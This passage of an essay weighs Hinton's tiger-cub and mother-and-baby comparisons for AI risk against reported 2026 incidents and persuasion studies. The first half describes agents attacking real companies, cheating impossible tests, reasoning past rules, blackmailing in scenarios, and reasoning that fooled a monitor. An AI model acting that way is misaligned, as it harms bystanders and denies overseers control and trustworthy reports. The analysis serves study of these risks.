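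Anthropic and AISI disagree about what caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It may come from better training, or the newer models may be better at noticing when they are being tested, as in Hinton's Volkswagen effect. In the simulated version of the incident, the newer models did harm only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were right, it is hard to know what they would have done in a real company's network.

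One comparison does suggest that training matters. While training Mythos 5, Anthropic had some exercises with impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left them out of the released model's training, partly because staff found the model more usable without them, and now considers this a mistake. Anthropic later trained a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 on a wider range of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The half-trained model that both started from averaged about 5.2.

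Developers can change an AI model's behaviour without making it less capable, whereas a tiger's owner can't do much to change its size or its temper. A more capable model can do more damage if it behaves badly, so the tiger comparison is a better guide to how much is at stake than to whether a more capable model will behave worse.

### Amoral agents and human words

The models' single-mindedness doesn't fit a tiger very well either. A tiger attacks for its own reasons, such as hunger or fear, and usually abandons a hunt that isn't working. The Claude models attacked strangers because somebody had set them an exercise, and each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours. AISI describes another model that was given a test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off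 a security alert.

This behaviour is more like that of the broom in Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which keeps fetching water after the house has flooded because the apprentice can't remember how to stop it. The broom doesn't want to drown anybody, so it would pass Hinton's test for the tiger cub, which was whether the cub would want to kill its owner. Developers also need to know whether a system will stop when its task would hurt someone. They have some hope that a tiger owner doesn't, because when Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

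Hinton saw the incidents as a sign of growing intelligence. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, he called them "somewhat scary" and predicted that as AIs get smarter, people will see "more and more complex intentions" and a growing ability to escape control. Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", told Egan in an interview at the same conference, "These models are not evil. They're amoral." He thought they hadn't known they were cheating and were just trying to complete their goals. Both men concluded that developers should make AI care about people.

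Anthropic's assessment, published a month later, supports each of them in part. The agents' methods were elaborate, as Hinton's remark would suggest, but they were only trying to finish the exercise. Goertzel was right that nothing pointed to malice, but his claim that the models didn't know they were cheating is harder to defend. In roughly 2 to 4 per cent of training episodes, Anthropic found that a model had recognised a rule and then argued its way round it. In one episode, Mythos 5 noted that paying for a ticket with a colleague's card might be financial misuse, then used the card, reasoning that it was in a test environment. AISI likewise found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and went beyond them.

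People who describe what a model intends or knows can be accused of anthropomorphism, that is, of treating a program as though it had a human mind. Gary Marcus's view that language models produce interactive fiction implies this criticism. Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the blackmail supports it somewhat, since a model that plays a part in a story needn't have a motive of its own. Experts on the incidents disagree about what the models knew. Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the non-profit CivAI, told Henrys that Mythos 5 had deceived people "with apparent awareness" that its target was real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI wasn't sure when the agent had understood this, or whether it had thought the whole scenario was fictional.

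In July, Anthropic explained that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such a strong claim based only on what the models said. By then its researchers had a better method, which was to restart a model from some point in the incident, change the evidence in front of it and watch what it did next. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed everything was simulated, evidence against this should have stopped it. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking until the proof was unambiguous.

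The method shows which changes in the evidence alter the model's behaviour, which is what its overseers need to know. Researchers can use it without deciding whether a program has beliefs. Used this way, "it believed the target was simulated" is a claim they can test. Hinton's remarks about intentions would be more useful if he tied them to such experiments.

### Have overseers been outwitted?

In most of the 2026 incidents, people didn't notice what the agents were doing because they weren't watching closely enough. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January that its first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed. A wider search covered 481 million records, and a first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. One person reading those 9.2 million at a minute each would need more than 17 years without a break, so people already rely on AI to check AI.

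Elsewhere, ordinary precautions worked or would have worked. The site where Mythos 5 published its malicious software took it down within an hour. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so stronger containment isn't always enough.

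In Anthropic's own cases, the closest thing to outwitting occurred when its monitoring system reviewed the Mythos 5 record. This monitor is a language model that reads records afterwards and flags dangerous actions. When Anthropic showed it the whole record, it flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to fool a monitor, but a more capable system could do so.

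Newer models are better equipped to evade monitoring. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra could alter its written reasoning on request in 60.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Does trained character carry over?

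Hinton's maternal proposal works only if an AI's concern for people lasts in situations its developers never foresaw. No experiment has tried to produce a mother's love, but Kutasov and colleagues tested whether better values in general would carry over to new situations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios.

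| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About as low |

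In the last row, the AI only gives advice, so the training is quite unlike the test. It still worked about as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, and this model also did best on a broader check of its behaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent.

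In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This supports Hinton's suggestion that developers should choose training text more carefully. The benefits of such training lasted through later reward-based training.

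But the behaviour that carried over was closer to the submission LeCun wants than to the behaviour of Hinton's AI mother, whom people can't dismiss. After training on the advice conversations, one model considered using Kyle's affair against him, but rejected this as manipulative and accepted the wipe because the organisation's leaders had the right to order it. Such submission lets people try again if the training has gone wrong.

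Bad habits learned in training can also carry over to other situations. One such habit is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Anthropic ran a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face with eight of its ordinary models, and none carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to reward hack carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

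The methods also didn't prevent the incidents of 2026. By May, Anthropic had used them on every model it had released since Opus 4.5, yet Opus 4.7 still attacked a company it knew to be real. Better values had carried over from conversations to fictional blackmail, but not reliably to a long technical task with no honest solution. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' results, which show that training can carry over to very different situations, but not how to ensure that it does. It would not be safe to leave a baby with a mother who cared for it everywhere except in one unfamiliar house, and developers can't yet tell in which situations a model's training will fail to carry over.

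### Predictions that nobody can test yet

Good evidence supports part of the tiger comparison. Systems that seem friendly in conversation have done harm when they had more freedom to act, and Anthropic's checks before release did not predict this. It is still unclear whether the danger rises with capability, because some developers' models have become more dangerous as they became more capable, while others' have become less so.

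The central claim of the species comparison, which remains untested, is about machines that are better than people at planning, persuasion and security all at once, and that use those advantages against people trying to stop them. The agents of 2026 deceived some people and evaded others, but their developers could still switch them off, study what they had done and retrain them. Kutasov and colleagues note that models were not yet capable enough for failures like blackmail to be catastrophic. Both the developers' control over these agents and the agents' escapes are weak evidence about whether people would stay in control of a superintelligence.

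Nobody has seen the hardest test of maternal concern either, which is whether concern trained into a system would last once the system could resist correction or rewrite itself. Models that behave well today do so while people can still correct them. Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*) thinks most current language models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

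Developers can retrain a model that breaks into a company's computers, but they could not retrain a superintelligence that had taken over. "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," Hinton said in October 2026.

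## Have the comparisons persuaded researchers or the public?

When Hinton introduced the tiger cub comparison in 2025, he also said that the public has to pressure governments to do something serious about AI, Fortune reports. A comparison can become famous without adding much to that pressure, because people may repeat it without understanding it, or understand it without changing their minds.

Outlets in English, Spanish, Romanian and Korean have carried at least one of the comparisons, and the tiger cub still appeared in headlines in September 2026, as in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*. Whether people understand the comparisons is less clear. Reports from Shanghai differed even on what the owner should train the tiger to do. According to Common Dreams, Hinton has also had to tell critics that he is saying there is a serious possibility that AI will wipe people out, not predicting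 that it will.

There is little direct evidence on whether the comparisons change minds. One of the closest tests is an informal poll of about 570 Americans, which included the second species argument (that AI could displace humans as humans displaced other species) but not the tiger cub or the mother and baby. Most other evidence is about related arguments, or about metaphors people came up with themselves.

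### Machine learning researchers

In 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and asked for their reactions to standard arguments for the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports Gates's finding that machine learning researchers prefer material that is technical rather than philosophical and written by people in their own field. Hinton is a leading researcher in the field, but his tiger cub comparison is not technical.

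These interviews took place before ChatGPT came out, and they were not designed to measure changes of mind. *Analyze transcripts*, an analysis of the interviews, cautions that not every researcher got every question. Interviewers sometimes skipped or added questions depending on what seemed to interest the person.

Field turned the main objections from 42 of the interviews into nine statements and asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning how far they agreed. Of these, 51 per cent thought drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, and 35 per cent thought people could always turn off AIs that behaved badly. While 43 per cent said catastrophic risks were generally overstated, 77 per cent said technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

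Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that they might not be able to control. Field describes the second group as thinking of future AIs as more like species than tools. The tiger cub comparison assumes that AI will have aims of its own, which the first group denies, so it will probably appeal most to people who are already worried.

Hinton's subgoal argument is meant to explain where such aims would come from, but 63 per cent of the experts Field surveyed either had never heard of instrumental convergence, as the idea is technically called, or knew only the term. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts. Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining them.

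That may be good advice, but the survey doesn't show that explaining the concepts would make anyone more concerned. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed replied.

In a much larger survey in 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, invited about 20,000 people and received answers from 2,778 researchers. Half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined his invitation because he thought many of the questions took the existential-risk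 perspective for granted. Even without this problem, we could learn from the survey how many researchers take the risk seriously, but not what convinced them.

Hinton changed his own mind because of what PaLM and other digital networks could do, not because of a comparison. Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li know the same technology and have heard Hinton's comparisons for years, but neither has been persuaded. NDTV's October 2026 article *Trump Doesn't Understand AI, Says Godfather Of AI* still lists LeCun among those who dismiss predictions of doom, and Li was still calling AI a tool in August 2026. Three famous people with public positions to defend are a poor sample, but they show that hearing the comparisons often isn't enough to change someone's mind.

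### Where the experts part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), first released in December 2025 and revised the following September, helps to explain why. It analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show, said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, using language models to break each guest's reasoning into premises and a conclusion. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and had no reservations about 196.

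For existential risk, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82 per cent of the pairs. The researchers then looked for the root of each dispute, meaning a disagreement that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed about every kind of premise equally often, the two columns below would match.

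| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what will follow, and much less about present facts or what would be bad. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

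LeCun and Yampolskiy use comparisons too. LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages from other AIs, as a spam filter does with junk email. Yampolskiy likens permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. A spam filter is useful even if it lets a few messages through, because a few do little harm. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure to control a superintelligence could be final, so LeCun's comparison won't persuade him until they settle whether that is true.

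The tiger cub comparison has a similar weakness. It conveys well that the outcome could be terrible, which few of the experts dispute, but explains little about how an AI would become dangerous. The mother and baby comparison is more relevant because it raises the question of whether developers could build a lasting concern for people into an AI. But Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons people gave in interviews, which may not be the ones that originally persuaded them.

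### What the public compares AI to

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public for comparisons. They recruited 12,933 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024, about 1,000 a month, with gaps in four of those months. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, education and ethnicity. Each person completed the sentence "AI is like" in their own words and then answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they would use it.

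After removing answers that a chatbot might have written, the researchers had 11,790 metaphors. They sorted most of these into 20 groups, using software first and then their own judgement. The most common were a tool (10 per cent), a brain (10 per cent) and a search engine (9 per cent). Only 2 per cent compared AI to an animal, and many of those referred to dog training. But two people made comparisons very similar to the tiger cub before Hinton used it on television. One called AI a tame wolf, cool but potentially dangerous, and the other compared it to a gentle dog that might suddenly bite.

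A further 4 per cent compared AI to a child, usually because it learns from the people around it. Hinton's hopeful comparison reverses the roles, making AI the mother and people the baby. None of the 20 groups of answers was for parents. The closest match was probably the fairy godmother, one of the folklore characters that made up 1 per cent of the answers.

Over the period, the share of metaphors that made AI sound human rose by 34 per cent, and the metaphors' average warmth (how friendly and trustworthy they made AI sound) rose by 41 per cent. Hinton was warning about AI throughout this time, but the public evidently warmed to it anyway. His warnings may still have had some effect, but millions of people were also trying chatbots and finding them helpful. The data end eight months before the tiger cub comparison appeared, so they don't measure its influence.

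People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less, and those who compared it to a brain or a god trusted it more. But the metaphors only modestly improved predictions of trust. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and how much people used AI accounted for 12 per cent of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors raised this to about 15 per cent, and adding the warmth, competence and human-likeness of each metaphor raised it to 21 per cent. Cheng and colleagues don't claim that the metaphors caused the differences in trust. Someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief.

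### Eleven arguments and one about music

In August 2024 AI Impacts published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, with counterarguments to each. One of the ten was the second species argument. In a comment on a repost of the list on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that they were concerned about AI but that none of the ten arguments explained why very well.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that* describes how Katja Grace and Nathan Young, who compiled the list, then tried the arguments on the public. They asked each person how likely it was that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or be "substantially disempowered", showed them one argument, and asked again. As a control, some people instead read an eleventh argument, that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

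In the main round of 500 people, 20 per cent raised their estimate after reading, 15 per cent lowered it and 65 per cent left it unchanged. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Arguments about human failings, dangerous tools and the speed of change raised estimates the most. The second species argument and two others about powerful new agents were in the next group down.

With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people would have read each argument. If 20 per cent of a group that size raise their estimates, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. Grace and Young call their poll "small and scrappy".

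The study is more useful for showing that people are poor judges of whether an argument has persuaded them. The argument about music came third in participants' ratings of how compelling the arguments were, although it gives no reason to fear anything. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 per cent to zero. Applause for Hinton's tiger cub comparison is therefore weak evidence that it has changed anyone's mind.

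Counterarguments also made a large difference. In a first round of 40 people, each argument had objections listed under it, and 21 lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. People often hear Hinton alongside someone who disagrees with him, so this small round may be closer to how his comparisons reach the public.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter suggested that this was because it mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5 per cent, while the average participant's initial estimate was 24 per cent. If that is right, Hinton's figure of 10 to 20 per cent would reassure listeners who already thought the risk was higher and frighten those who thought it was lower.

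### Crime as a beast

The best-known evidence that a metaphor can change what people want done about a problem comes from a 2011 study by the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky. Participants read a short report about rising crime in an invented city. The statistics were the same for everyone, but one version called crime a beast preying on the city and the other called it a virus infecting the city. Roughly seven in ten of those who read about a beast proposed tougher enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read about a virus. When asked what had influenced them, most participants pointed to the statistics, and hardly anyone mentioned the metaphor.

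Cheng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that metaphors can change behaviour without people noticing, but later experiments have had mixed results. In 2014, Gerard Steen, W. Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers ran four experiments that added a version of the report with no metaphor, and found no effect of the metaphor on which measures people preferred. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that opinion about crime had changed since their first studies. They revised the list of measures people could choose from and found the effect again.

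An effect that depends on the list of answers is probably small. It may also be a poor guide to the effect of Hinton's comparisons. The beast was a passing phrase in a report about something else, whereas Hinton asks people to think about the tiger and tells them what to conclude. His comparison could work better because it is harder to miss, or worse because it is easier to argue with.

### Do frightening warnings help?

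Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of most of the chips used to train AI, thinks predictions like Hinton's do harm. He attacked Hinton's estimate in an interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein released on 23 September 2026. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang called such predictions hurtful and said they could put young people off going to college by making them expect AI to take their jobs. In an earlier interview, reported in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang criticises the 'AI 'doomer narrative'*, he said that talk of the end of the world was scaring people away from investing in making AI safer.

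According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), he also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and cited a failed forecast. In 2016 Hinton had said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they did. Hospitals still need radiologists. This is a fair reason to doubt Hinton's timing, and it shows that people can get bad career advice from a confident warning. But the forecast was about jobs, as is the fear that Huang thinks will keep students away from college, so neither is much help in judging warnings of losing control.

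NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports that in September Hinton again called his odds a gut feeling. He says he gives a number to show that the risk is serious. Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that he also called Huang's confidence misplaced, because nobody can calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before. That argument applies to Huang's figure, a 0 per cent chance that AI will destroy the world by 2030, at least as much as to Hinton's. The two figures don't conflict, since Hinton's isn't limited to the next four years.

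Listeners may mistake a number meant to convey seriousness for a measurement. In Hinton's example, a 10 per cent chance of a bus crash could be a real statistic, because bus companies keep records of crashes, but nobody has such records for superintelligences. The tiger cub comparison avoids this problem because no one could mistake it for a calculation.

Hinton also points out that Huang wants to sell more chips. That is a reason to check Huang's claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. His interests may still affect which comparisons he accepts. In the spring of 2026, when Nvidia was lobbying to sell more chips to China, Dwarkesh Patel presented him with a comparison between AI and enriched uranium, which would support limits on selling chips abroad. Huang called the analogy "lousy and illogical", according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God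 complex' for AI stigma* (2026).

Huang thinks AI companies can contain their experiments. Yet he told Klein that if they really had no way to do so, "we have to shut the labs down", Dina reports. In Hinton's comparison, that would mean getting rid of the tiger, which Hinton says is impossible. So the two men disagree less about what to do with an uncontrollable AI than about whether anyone is likely to build one, much as Koçak and colleagues found with the podcast guests.

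Li, who doesn't sell chips, makes a more balanced complaint. On the panel with Hinton in August 2026, she objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" but said that "total utopian talk" didn't help either, Egan reports. Hinton answered that there could be problems unless people worry now, and that companies investing in AI have an interest in saying it won't go rogue. His answer doesn't address Li's worry about how people respond to fear. Fear might lead them to demand better safety rules or to give up on the subject.

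Hinton seems to doubt that words will be enough to persuade people. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, he compared the break-in at Hugging Face to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in an interview with *The Guardian* in the autumn of 2026. He expected something more like Chernobyl by the end of 2027, such as an attack that blacks out the power grid or paralyses the financial system for a week. He said people could recover from that, and it might finally make them pay attention.

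### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could find out whether the comparisons work without waiting for a disaster. They would need to assign people at random to read one of five short texts:

1. A text about AI and music, as a control.

2. The subgoal argument in plain words.

3. The tiger cub comparison alone.

4. The subgoal argument with the tiger cub.

5. The subgoal argument with the mother and baby.

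The researchers would ask everyone how likely they thought loss of control was and which policies they supported, once before reading, once straight afterwards and once a month later. To check understanding, they could also ask whether an AI that wished nobody any harm could still be dangerous. People who understood the subgoal argument should say yes, while those who remember only the tiger might say no.

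Comparing texts 2 and 4 would show what the tiger adds to the argument, and comparing texts 1 and 3 would show the tiger's effect on its own. If the tiger alone persuaded as many people as the tiger with the argument, it would be an effective slogan, but people would be reacting to the animal rather than to Hinton's reasons.

The study would have to be much larger than Grace and Young's. Suppose 20 per cent of people raise their estimate after one text and 25 per cent after another. Call these shares *p*₁ and *p*₂. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

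*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. This comes to about 1,090 per group, or some 5,450 for all five texts. If half the readers of each text also saw a reply from someone like LeCun, the number would double. That is still fewer people than Cheng and colleagues recruited.

Machine learning researchers would need a separate study, because far fewer of them are available and many have already heard the comparisons. Whoever runs it could first ask participants whether they see AI as a tool or an agent. If the tiger cub comparison persuaded only those who already saw AI as an agent, it would be reinforcing a belief rather than changing one.
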